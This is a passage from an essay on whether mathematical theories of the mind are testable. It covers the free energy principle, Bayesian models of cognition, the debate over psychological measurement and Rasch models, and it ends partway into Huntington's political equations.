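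Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue more broadly in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody subjected Centaur to severe tests, and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment because it lacks basic human limits. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Bowers and colleagues add that even a model without these faults might explain nothing. Binz and colleagues present Centaur partly as a tool for finding explanations. For one decision-making experiment, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler model missed, and used these to improve the simpler model. The improved model describes how people combine rules of thumb, and other researchers can test it without Centaur.

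### Mathematics that impresses without being tested

Readers may give a formula credit before anyone has tested it. The mathematician Kimmo Eriksson looked for this effect in an online experiment, reported in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012). He asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to read two research abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson chose one of the two at random and added a sentence at the end about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

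| Area of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect is modest relative to the 21-point standard deviation of individual differences between the two ratings. Sixteen people with medical degrees are too few to show whether that group is unaffected. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training cannot judge an equation and so give it the benefit of the doubt, but the groups may differ in other ways. Experience with research papers did not seem to reduce the effect, which was at least as large among people with experience of over 100 reports as among those with experience of 10 to 100.

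Specialists can mislead each other in subtler ways. In 2015 the economist Paul Romer coined the word "mathiness" for papers that mix words and symbols without linking them tightly. The symbols follow exact rules, but the words attached to them can shift in meaning, so a result about the symbols is mistaken for a result about the economy. One of Romer's examples was a growth model with an input called "location". He thought the paper didn't tie this input to anything measurable. Meehl (1998) had made a similar complaint in *Power of Quantitative Thinking*, writing that social scientists often have measured data and mathematical concepts but only tenuous links between them.

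In 2018, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt used Romer's word, "mathiness", for mathematics in machine learning that impresses or obscures where it should clarify. One of their examples was the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. The paper included a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, roughly those with a single valley. Training the neural networks in the paper's experiments is not a convex problem, and other researchers later found an error in the proof. Engineers kept using Adam because it worked in practice.

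Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that this pattern is common in AI. He distinguishes clear concepts, scientific understanding and reliable performance, and argues that modern AI has advanced mainly through reliable performance. He considers the field comparatively strong on reproducibility because researchers can copy code, data and models exactly. But two implementations of the same algorithm can perform quite differently, and the method that appears best often changes with the experimental setup.

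The field is weaker at prediction. Researchers know every equation in a neural network, but the networks are so complicated that researchers seldom predict a result and then test the prediction. More often they try something and see what happens. Most of the regularities they find hold only in similar settings. Nguyen names scaling laws and the infinite-width theories as the main exceptions. Reproducing a result shows that it was not an accident of one laboratory's code, but it does not test an explanation of the result, because researchers would get the same numbers even if the explanation were wrong.

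### Shelter for young theories

A strict demand for tests might make scientists abandon good ideas too early. In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's was about 35.5, and better measurements still did not give a whole number. A century later, researchers found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one. The main error was the auxiliary assumption that a pure element contains only one kind of atom. Lakatos used this case to argue that scientists should be lenient with a young research programme.

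Meehl had some sympathy with this view. He blamed researchers for bad habits but thought the lack of exact predictions was "nobody's fault", since most psychological theories were not developed enough to make them. Forcing numbers out of such a theory too early can produce equations like Herbart's, which were precise but not based on measurement.

It is hard to decide when to stop sheltering a programme. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, pointed out that the advice rules nothing out without a time limit, and that any limit is arbitrary because a programme might recover the day after. Without a limit, theories can also go without either succeeding or failing. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, observed that theories in the softer parts of psychology usually fade away as people lose interest.

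But deciding whether to keep working on a theory is different from deciding whether to believe it. Chemists in 1860 could reasonably pursue Prout's idea, but they had no good reason to accept it while chlorine's measured atomic weight was 35.5. Similarly, supporters of a new mathematical theory of the mind can ask for time, and they can say in advance which results would make them give up which assumption. Until they have such results, the theory's equations are a reason to test it but not to accept it. Defenders of some formal frameworks go further and do not regard the framework as a claim about the world.

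## The case that a formal framework need not be testable itself

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has spent about twenty years developing the free energy principle, a mathematical description of brains, bacteria and anything else that persists as if they were drawing inferences about their surroundings. He does not present it as refutable by experiment. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) compares it to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics. That principle assigns a number, the action, to every path a ball might take, and the ball follows a path whose action barely changes when the path is altered slightly. A physicist has to supply the ball's mass and the forces on it before the principle yields a particular path. If a camera then shows the ball somewhere else, the physicist corrects the assumed forces and keeps the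 principle.

To apply Friston's free energy principle, a researcher has to supply a generative model, which is a set of probabilities for how hidden causes produce what a system senses. Friston and colleagues write that committing to a specific generative model means committing to a specific, falsifiable theory. They consider the mathematics itself unfalsifiable, but allow that its postulates might not hold for the things it is supposed to describe. In a June 2026 interview in The Montreal Review, *If I Exist I Have Adapted*, Friston called the principle a tool or method, not a theory.

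### Free energy in a two-state example

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Before the rustle, its generative model gave a probability of 0.5 that a snake was there. A rustle has a probability of 0.8 if there is a snake and 0.2 if there isn't. The probability of both a snake and a rustle is therefore 0.4, and the probability of a rustle but no snake is 0.1, so the total probability of a rustle is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the animal should now assign a probability of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, to the snake. Statisticians call this updated probability the posterior.

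The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, which here is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Variational free energy also depends on what the animal actually believes. If q(s) is the probability it gives to each hidden state s, and o is the observation, then

F = Σ q(s)·[ln q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

If the animal ignores the rustle and still believes 50/50, this comes to

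0.5·(ln 0.5 − ln 0.4) + 0.5·(ln 0.5 − ln 0.1) ≈ 0.916

Since P(o, s) equals P(s|o)·P(o), the sum always splits into the surprise, here 0.693, and a measure of how far the belief is from the posterior, here 0.223. The second part is never negative, and it is zero only when the belief equals the posterior. A belief of 80 per cent matches the posterior and brings free energy down to 0.693, while an overconfident 95 per cent brings it back up to 0.787.

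Statisticians find F useful because they can calculate it without knowing the surprise. Calculating the surprise requires a sum over every possible combination of causes. That is easy with two states, but 30 causes that may each be present or absent have over a billion combinations. A computer can instead adjust a belief step by step to lower F. Andrews traces the method from Richard Feynman's work in statistical physics, where free energy was a physical quantity, to machine learning in the 1990s, where it became purely statistical. Friston's free energy is the statistical kind and doesn't measure physical energy.

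Changing its belief can lower the animal's free energy by at most 0.223. To lower the surprise itself, it has to change what it senses. If its model gives snakes a probability of only 0.1, a rustle has a surprise of 1.35 and silence a surprise of 0.30, so moving somewhere quiet reduces surprise. Friston's theory of action, active inference, is built on this idea.

### From an identity to a claim about brains

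The arithmetic holds for any probabilities, so nothing about animals follows from it alone. To apply it to animals, Friston and colleagues ask what must be true of a "thing" that persists. They define a thing by a boundary, called a Markov blanket. Once the state of the boundary is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. They also assume that the thing keeps returning to a range of characteristic states, as a fish stays in water. States outside that range are improbable for it and therefore surprising.

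A heated room shows how much follows from a definition like this. Let x be the number of degrees above or below the set temperature. Heating and cooling pull x back towards zero at a rate k, while draughts push it about at random:

dx/dt = −kx + noise

If the noise has variance 2Γ per unit of time, the temperatures form a bell curve with variance Γ/k. Apart from a constant, the surprise of a temperature is then kx²/2Γ, and its slope is kx/Γ. Multiplying this slope by −Γ gives −kx, which is the pull in the original equation. So one can say that the room moves down the slope of its own surprise, but this only restates the original equation, and a heating engineer would learn nothing new from it.

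If states inside the boundary vary systematically with states outside it, one can pair each internal state with a probability distribution over the external states and read it as a belief about them. The system's tendency to stay in its characteristic states then counts as lowering free energy. All this follows from the assumptions, but whether a real animal satisfies them is an empirical question. Bodies grow and age, for example, so they never settle into one fixed range of states. Friston and others have since developed a version based on paths through time, which does not need a fixed range.

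None of this says what neurons do. For that, researchers need a process theory, a specific claim about how a system works that they build within the framework. The best known is predictive coding, which Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, obtains by adding three approximations, including one that treats beliefs as bell curves. In the simplest case, free energy then becomes, apart from constants,

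F = (o − μ)²/2v₁ + (μ − m)²/2v₂

where o is the sensory reading, m is what the brain expected, μ is its current estimate, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the reading and the expectation. Suppose someone expects a cup to be 40 centimetres away and their eyes indicate 50. With equal variances, F is lowest at an estimate of 45. If the eyes' variance is only a quarter of the expectation's, the best estimate is 48.

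According to predictive coding, higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back the errors, and the estimates shift until the errors balance. Brain recordings could show that no neurons carry such errors, which would make predictive coding wrong but leave the formula for free energy unaffected.

Active inference is also a process theory, and neuroscientists have compared its predictions with those of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), which defends the framework, describes active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. Planning requires beliefs about the future, but the principle relates a system's internal states only to what is happening outside it at the same time. If this is right, even a successful test of active inference would not confirm the principle.

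### Andrews on praise and criticism

Commentators have long disagreed about the status of the free energy principle. Colombo and Wright, in *First principles in the life sciences*, note that people have called it a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. Andrews thinks both its admirers and its critics are mostly mistaken, because they use one name for both the model structure and the models researchers have built on it.

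These models cover neurons, embryos and social behaviour, and some of them conflict. Authors have used the same equations to support both dualism and materialism. In *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* (2016), Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld argue that the principle does not depend on the view that perception is inference and also fits ecological psychology, which rejects that view. A single theory that implied all these things would contradict itself. Andrews therefore reserves "free energy principle" for the equations and calls the rest "FEP models". On this usage the equations have no empirical content, and Andrews does not consider this a fault. People likewise don't ask what evidence supports Conway's Game of Life, a set of rules for switching the cells of a grid on and off.

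A well-known objection illustrates Andrews's point. The objection is that if animals avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. But what counts as surprising depends on the generative model, and an animal whose model makes light and food probable would find a dark room very surprising. The objection works only against models in which the animal expects darkness. By the same reasoning, people who praise the principle for explaining how organisms resist decay are crediting equations with something that only an interpreted model could do.

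Andrews admits that this seems to shift the problem to the individual models, which researchers must now assess separately. It also leaves open why they should use these equations at all. Beren Millidge suggests an answer in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020). He invents a "Principle of Prime Action", on which every particle moves so that its action is a prime number. Nobody could refute this, because one can always find some formula that makes the action prime. Yet the principle of least action is better, because the formulas it needs are usually simple. So researchers can compare even unfalsifiable principles by the models they lead to.

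### The charge that the principle says nothing about brains

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, accepts this standard and thinks the free energy principle does badly on it. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he compares it with Noether's theorem, which links every symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. The theorem is also true by proof alone, but physicists who try to avoid it end up proving it again in their ordinary work. Byrnes says he has yet to see a specific claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it. The cortex does seem to predict sensory input and learn from its errors, but people had that idea before Friston. The principle also applies equally to bacteria, so Byrnes doubts it is a good starting point for questions about human curiosity or self-reflection.

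Byrnes illustrates the point with a thermostat. In the language of active inference, a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat's spring is sticky, or if two thermostats must both switch on before the heater starts. Anyone who thinks of the device as ordinary feedback control can answer easily, but he bets that someone who thinks of it as making predictions would struggle. He also worries that using "prediction" so broadly hides a real difference. A weather computer produces a signal designed to match a later one, which a thermostat does not do. People can also expect things they don't want, which is awkward for a theory that uses expectations in place of desires.

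*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that the framework is valuable mainly because it is general, offering one vocabulary for agents of any design, including ones nobody has built yet. Control theory suits devices that engineers designed, but brains and neural networks grow or learn. The reply adds that active inference includes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise reward, as a limiting case. It does not mention that the broader framework therefore rules out less than reinforcement learning does.

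Other critics accuse Friston of mistaking the map for the territory, because the equations describe a brain as inferring and he concludes that it really does infer. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the accusation is itself a fallacy. They say the principle models "that part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map". On their account, the scientist has a model of the animal, the animal has a model of its surroundings, and the mathematics distinguishes the two. By their definition, anything infers if its states serve to estimate the states of something else, and they concede that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief".

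This reply answers the charge of confusion. But under such a broad definition, a stone that warms and cools with the air is inferring the air's temperature, so saying that "the brain performs inference" doesn't distinguish brains from stones.

Friston defends the phrase "as if" in a similar way. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, and at that scale the description is exact, even though anyone landing there needs to know about the craters. He argues that at a suitable scale the activity of neurons is mathematically equivalent to inference. However, the astronomer can use the description to predict the moon's orbit. If inference and neural dynamics are strictly equivalent, every observation that fits one also fits the other, and no experiment can show that the brain is "really" inferring. Calling it inference might still help someone think of a better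 model.

### Neurons in a dish

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of such a model. The team grew brain cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. Once a second for about four minutes, a computer randomly set each of two hidden sources to on or off and sent pulses through 32 of the electrodes accordingly. Half of these electrodes followed source 1 with 75 per cent probability and source 2 otherwise, and the other half did the reverse, so the cells received only mixtures of the two sources. The team ran the same sequence in 100 sessions with rests in between. Over time, some cells came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2.

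Isomura and colleagues modelled each culture as a single layer of simple artificial neurons. In such a network, activity and learning reduce the same cost function, which earlier work had shown to have the same form as free energy under a particular generative model. In this unusually exact construal, activity stands for beliefs about the sources, connection strengths for beliefs about how the sources are mixed, and firing thresholds for prior beliefs about how often a source is on.

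The team used two drugs to test the model's claim about thresholds. In simulations, the network failed to separate the sources when its prior was 0.2 or 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5. Diazepam, which makes neurons less excitable, and bicuculline, which makes them more excitable, both impaired learning in the cultures. The model implied this, but many other accounts also predict problems when neurons fire too little or too much.

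In the main test, the team fitted the model to the first 10 sessions and used it to predict the other 90. Across 30 cultures, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent, and the team reports predicting more than 80 per cent of the responses in session 100. In the earlier *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, Isomura and Friston (2018) had asked only whether the responses of such cultures were consistent with ideal inference. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls the newer result the most direct evidence yet that cultured neurons perform this kind of inference.

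The figures are less impressive than they look. The 4 per cent is a squared error divided by the squared size of the strengths, so it corresponds to an error of up to 20 per cent in the strengths themselves. The team also inferred the strengths by fitting the same network model to the later responses, rather than measuring them directly. The responses are a more independent check, but because every session used the same sequence, a forecast of no change after session 10 might also have got many of them right. Neither headline figure shows how much better the model did than such a forecast.

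Even with these reservations, the result is evidence for the network model and its learning rule in cultures of this kind, but it is much harder to count as evidence for the free energy principle. The same predictions follow from the cost function whether or not anyone calls it free energy. If they had failed, the team could have looked for a different cost function, and Isomura and colleagues cite a theorem that any system minimising a cost function under uncertainty can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference. The experiment therefore could not have refuted the principle. The framework did give the team the idea that activity and learning reduce the same quantity, which might not have been true of real neurons, and this idea allowed them to derive a learning rule from recordings of activity.

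### Bayesian models of cognition

Psychologists have had much the same dispute about models that treat perception, language and reasoning as Bayesian inference. Such a model needs a prior, a likelihood for each observation and often a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) gives the example of seeing someone on campus who looks like your friend John. How confident you should be that he is John depends on whether John works there, lives next door to you, or died 20 years ago.

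Bowers and Davis complain that theorists can adjust all these ingredients after seeing the data. The prior alone gives them a lot of freedom, as the snake example shows. Someone who hears the rustle and gives the snake a probability of 80 per cent is reasoning perfectly if their prior was 0.5. An answer of 50 per cent is optimal for a prior of 0.2, and 95 per cent for a prior of about 0.83. Every answer except 0 and 100 per cent is optimal for some prior, so a theorist who picks the prior afterwards can call any such answer optimal. Bowers and Davis call the results "just so" stories. They add that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with simpler ones in which people use rules of thumb that work fairly well, although the two often predict nearly the same behaviour.

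Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a related criticism in 2011. According to Mangalam's *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025), they argued that many of these models have too few constraints, neglect mechanisms and risk being metaphors instead of theories.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that models can be falsified but frameworks typically cannot. They point out that the germ theory of disease could also be called unfalsifiable. An observation can refute the claim that a particular microbe causes a particular disease, but no single observation refutes the general idea that microbes cause diseases. They judge frameworks much as Lakatos judged research programmes, by their record of successful new predictions.

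They also deny that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. Someone who builds a neural network model chooses its architecture, training data and learning method, and these choices are often harder to see than a stated prior. One of their examples is that people recognise common words more easily when reading, an effect that follows the logarithm of a word's frequency. Other modellers include the logarithm because it fits the data, but in Dennis Norris's Bayesian model it is there because a word's frequency serves as its prior probability. Bowers and Davis used the same model in their rejoinder to question what such explanations add to the claim that people perform nearly optimally.

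Researchers can solve the flexibility problem in practice by fixing the prior before looking at the answers. In the snake example, a person with a prior of 0.2 must move from 50 to 80 per cent after a second, independent rustle, and any other answer counts against the model. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum went further in a 2006 study of everyday predictions, taking their priors from real statistics on quantities such as lifespans. Griffiths and colleagues also cite a study of perception that compared a Bayesian model with seven non-Bayesian rivals. These examples show that individual Bayesian models can face tests they might fail, though not how common such care is.

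### Claiming credit for the framework

If a framework cannot lose credit when one of its models fails, it should not gain credit when another succeeds. Its defenders do not always accept this. In their reply to Bowers and Davis, Griffiths and colleagues write that Bayesian modellers rarely aim to show that people are optimal. Yet Bowers and Davis quote Griffiths and Tenenbaum's conclusion that everyday judgements "follow the same optimal statistical principles as perception and memory". They also quote a paper co-written by Nick Chater, another author of the reply, which describes it as increasingly plausible that human thinking is close to optimal in core domains.

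These are claims about people in general, but the evidence for them consists of particular models of particular tasks. Testing the claims would require researchers to sample tasks without knowing how well people do on them. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues from a series of case studies that the selection of tasks, and of models to fit them, is a serious weakness in this research.

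Mangalam accuses supporters of the Bayesian brain of retreating to metaphor when asked about mechanisms, and of returning to mechanisms when told the metaphor is loose. Isomura and colleagues were more careful, since they named their process theory and made predictions with it. But they still conclude that their results highlight the validity of the free energy principle, even though the predictions came from a model of a single layer of artificial neurons with a particular learning rule.

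Researchers can credit a framework with leading them to good models, and they can compare frameworks on that record. But to claim that the evidence supports a framework's account of the mind, they have to name the model they used to make the prediction and say what result would have made them reject that model. The credit then belongs to the model. Isomura and colleagues suggest that abnormal prior beliefs might also explain hallucinations in schizophrenia, but their success with rat neurons supports that idea no more than Volterra's success with fish supported Lotka's chemistry.

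## The case that measurement must come before mathematics

Researchers can compare a model with the facts only if they can measure what its symbols stand for, and Herbart had no way to measure the strength of an idea. Gustav Fechner, a German physicist, thought he had found a way to measure sensations. In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), he built on Ernst Weber's earlier finding that the smallest change people can notice in a stimulus is a roughly constant fraction of it. For lifted weights the fraction is about 2 per cent, so people can just tell 102 grams from 100, or 1,020 from 1,000.

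Fechner used this just noticeable difference as his unit of sensation. Going from 100 grams to 200 takes 35 steps of 2 per cent, and so does going from 200 to 400. If every step adds the same amount to the sensation, then so does every doubling of the weight. This gives Fechner's law:

S = k·log(I/I₀)

Here S is the strength of the sensation, I is the stimulus, I₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can detect, and k is a constant.

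But Weber's finding does not show that every step adds the same amount. If each step instead makes the sensation 1 per cent stronger, 35 steps multiply it by about 1.42, and sensation follows a power function of the stimulus. This power law and Fechner's logarithmic law both agree with every observation about which weights people can tell apart. Choosing between them requires comparing the size of a step in sensation near 100 grams with the size of one near 1,000 grams. The physiologist Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that such a comparison had no definite meaning. Fechner dismissed his critics' objections as "mere writing in the sand", as the psychologist Joel Michell (2000) recounts in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*.

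### A committee on sensation

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee of physicists and psychologists whether sensation could be measured. One member, the physicist Norman Campbell, held that all measurement rests on physical operations that work like addition. For example, the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. Density has no such operation, but physicists can calculate it from mass and volume, which do. Nobody had found a way to add one sensation to another.

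The committee debated for seven years. An interim report recorded one member's complaint that his colleagues "came out by that same door as they went in". The final report, in 1940, concentrated on the sone scale of loudness, which the American psychologist S. S. Stevens and a colleague had built by asking listeners to judge the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. One member wrote that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what adding sensations meant. Others disagreed, and the 19 members never settled the question.

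In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that the real issue was the meaning of "measurement". He defined it very broadly as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", and distinguished four kinds of scale. The scales differ in how one can change the numbers without losing information, and therefore in which calculations make sense.

| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | Statistics it adds |
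|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any swap of labels | Counts, most common class |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Length, weight | Multiplying by a positive constant | Comparisons such as "twice as long" |

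Water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On an ordinal scale, where only the order of the scores has meaning, even averages can mislead. Suppose three pupils in one class score 4, 4 and 4 on a test with such a scale, and three in another score 1, 2 and 7. The first class has the higher average, 4 against about 3.3. But a teacher could just as well report the squares of the scores, which keep the same order, and then the second class has the higher average, 18 against 16. The first class has the higher median either way.

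Stevens thought most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, including those for intelligence, though he classed his own sone scale of loudness as a ratio scale. Strictly, psychologists should not have been averaging scores from ordinal scales. Stevens still allowed it because it often led to fruitful results, but he warned that the averages would be wrong to the extent that the intervals were unequal.

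### Order without quantity

Michell thinks Stevens's definition made it too easy to avoid the committee's question. Anyone can devise a rule for assigning numbers to people, so by this definition anyone can measure anything. Under the older, stricter definition, measuring a length means finding how many times it contains a unit, which is possible only because lengths add up. Kinship and grammar have structure too, but it isn't additive. Whether mathematical ability resembles length or kinship is an empirical question, and Michell says psychometrics, the field that develops mental tests, has never seriously tried to answer it. He calls the field pathological because it accepts the hypothesis that mental abilities resemble length without testing it, then uses Stevens's definition to disguise the omission.

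A property can be ordered without being a quantity. In an ordered property, one of any two different levels is greater, and if a exceeds b and b exceeds c, then a exceeds c. A quantity must meet further conditions, which Otto Hölder formulated in 1901 and Michell (2008) sets out in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* The main one is that if a exceeds b, some amount d makes up the difference exactly, so that a = b + d. Levels that add up in this way also stand in ratios to each other. If a has grown and b has shrunk, order alone is enough to show that the ratio a/b has risen, but if both have grown, it is not enough to show whether the ratio has risen or fallen.

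Test answers may not even be enough to rank the people who gave them. Suppose Ann answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly, Ben answers 1 and 2, and Carl answers 4 and 5. Ann answered every question Ben did and one more, but she and Carl answered different questions. Counting correct answers gives scores of 3, 2 and 2, which places Ann above Carl and ties Ben with Carl. Carl's place in that ranking comes from the counting, because the answers themselves give only a partial order, with Ann above Ben.

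Michell attributes the neglect to psychologists' wish to belong to the quantitative sciences and, later, to win research grants. Even if he is right about these motives, they don't affect whether abilities are quantities. He also says that his criticism would not apply to psychometricians if they openly treated quantity as a provisional assumption that should be tested.

### How order can reveal quantity

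Until the 1960s it was unclear how to run such a test without a way of adding abilities together. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed, in their theory of additive conjoint measurement, that order can be enough if two properties jointly produce a third. In Michell's example, ability and motivation jointly determine how well people perform. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cat, in increasing order of ability, do equivalent tasks at three levels of motivation, and a judge ranks the nine performances from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

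| | Low motivation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cat | 6 | 8 | 9 |

If ability and motivation are quantities whose effects add up, these ranks must satisfy a condition called double cancellation. Write A, B and C for the three people's abilities and l, m and h for the levels of motivation. Ben at low motivation did better than Ana at medium, and Cat at medium did better than Ben at high:

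B + l > A + m

C + m > B + h

Adding the two lines and cancelling B and m from both sides leaves

C + l > A + h

So Cat at low motivation must do better than Ana at high motivation. She does, ranking 6 to Ana's 5, so the table passes the test. Adding abilities of 0, 20 and 45 to motivation levels of 0, 15 and 36 would reproduce all nine ranks.

The next table differs only in that those two performances have changed places.

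| | Low motivation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cat | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Performance still rises with ability at every level of motivation, and with motivation for every person. The first two inequalities hold as before (3 > 2 and 8 > 7). But Cat at low motivation now ranks below Ana at high motivation (5 < 6), so the table fails, and no values for ability and motivation can be added together to produce this order. Rescoring the performances on a different scale would not help, because the result depends only on their order.

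A pass on one such table is weak evidence. Nine performances can be ranked in 42 ways that rise with both ability and motivation, and 36 of these satisfy double cancellation, so a ranking chosen at random from the 42 would pass six times out of seven. Larger tables are a stricter test because a four-by-four table contains 16 three-by-three tables, which must all pass, and there are further conditions. According to Michell, by 2008 researchers had worked out tests only for double cancellation and the next condition, triple cancellation.

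A failed test alone doesn't show that the attributes aren't quantities, either. The judge may have confused two similar performances, or Ana and Cat may respond to motivation differently. The test also depends on the assumption that the effects add up, but two quantities might combine in some other way.

### Intervals made from errors

Many psychometricians think they already run tests of this kind. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in 1960 in which the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends only on the difference between the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty β:

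P = e^(θ − β)/(1 + e^(θ − β))

The model puts people and questions on a single scale. If a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, and two more raise it to 88 per cent. Researchers can check whether the model fits the answers.

In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) defend such models against Michell. They describe Rasch's model as conjoint measurement with room for error, and report that researchers often reject models of this type because they fit badly. They accept that a test of fit never tests the assumption of quantity alone, because it also tests whether the questions depend on only one ability and whether the curve has the right shape. They see nothing pathological in this, since Duhem had said much the same about physics.

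They also argue that Michell relies too heavily on double cancellation. A question might be hard for very intelligent people because they look for a more complicated answer than the examiner intended. Such a question could break the additive pattern even if intelligence were a quantity.

Michell replies that good fit is not very persuasive here, partly because test developers usually start with many questions and discard those that fit badly. He also points out a paradox. If researchers could remove every source of error, people would always correctly answer the questions within their ability and always fail the rest, so their answers would reveal only the order of the people and the questions. Better data would give researchers less information, so the apparent distances between abilities must come from the errors.

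The distances could be real despite the paradox. If a chess player beats one opponent in 55 per cent of their games and another in 95 per cent, the player is probably closer in skill to the first opponent, and nobody could tell this if the better player always won. But turning such percentages into distances requires an assumption about how luck varies. Michell therefore says that claims to measure abilities with these models rest on the models' weakest part, the assumed distribution of errors. Fechner had the same difficulty, because his unit also came from people's errors.

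### What a test measures

Psychologists who published and used tests faced the different question of whether a test of anxiety measured anxiety at all. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Some tests were simple to check. A college, for example, could calculate the correlation between applicants' entrance exam scores and their later grades. But anxiety has no outcome like grades to compare test scores with. For such cases the committee introduced the term "construct validity", based on an idea from Paul Meehl and a colleague. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea.

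Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation. But if someone says that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead. The two interpretations lead to different predictions, for example about how much the same students would sweat if something threatened their finances. To defend an interpretation, a researcher has to state a network of laws connecting the property to other properties and to observations, and then test those connections.

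Psychologists adopted the term "construct validity" more readily than the validation work it requires. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

Even a thorough study of construct validity would not answer Michell's objection. The anxiety test could pass every check even if a rise from 30 to 40 points meant something quite different from a rise from 40 to 50. A measure can also be quantitative without being valid. The length of a child's foot is a quantity, and it correlates with reading ability because older children have longer feet and read better, but it does not measure reading ability.

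### Useful without proof

A test helps a college choose applicants if high scorers usually get better grades, whether or not ability is a quantity. Michell agrees, since prediction needs only a statistical relationship between scores and results. Some psychometricians use models that only rank people, which is enough for many purposes.

The psychologist Susan Embretson also defends interval scores. She admits that psychological theories rarely supply a natural unit, but says that intervals in Rasch's model still have a uniform meaning. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, wherever a person starts on the scale. Michell replies that convenience is no reason to believe an empirical claim. Both points seem right. If the model fits, the unit describes how often people answer correctly, but equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in whatever enables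 them to answer.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A ranking is enough to pick the best ten applicants, but not to show that a teaching programme halved the gap between strong and weak pupils, or that one AI system's lead over another on a benchmark has doubled. An equation that adds or divides abilities needs even more justification.

The history of temperature suggests that measurement need not be complete before the mathematics begins. Early instruments showed only which of two things was hotter. To get degrees, their makers assumed that a liquid expands evenly as it warms. But different liquids expand differently, so when a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer with the same fixed points read about 44. Physicists compared instruments for consistency, and in the mid-nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the new theory of heat to define temperature without reference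 to any particular substance. By then, physicists had long treated temperature as a quantity without being able to justify it. Michell demands a similar justification from psychology, in the form of a theory that explains why one question requires exactly twice the ability of another.

### Huntington's equations

In 1968 the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington published *Political Order in Changing Societies*, a book about why modernising countries become unstable. It summarised part of the argument in three equations:

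social mobilisation / economic development = social frustration

social frustration / mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation / political institutionalisation = political instability

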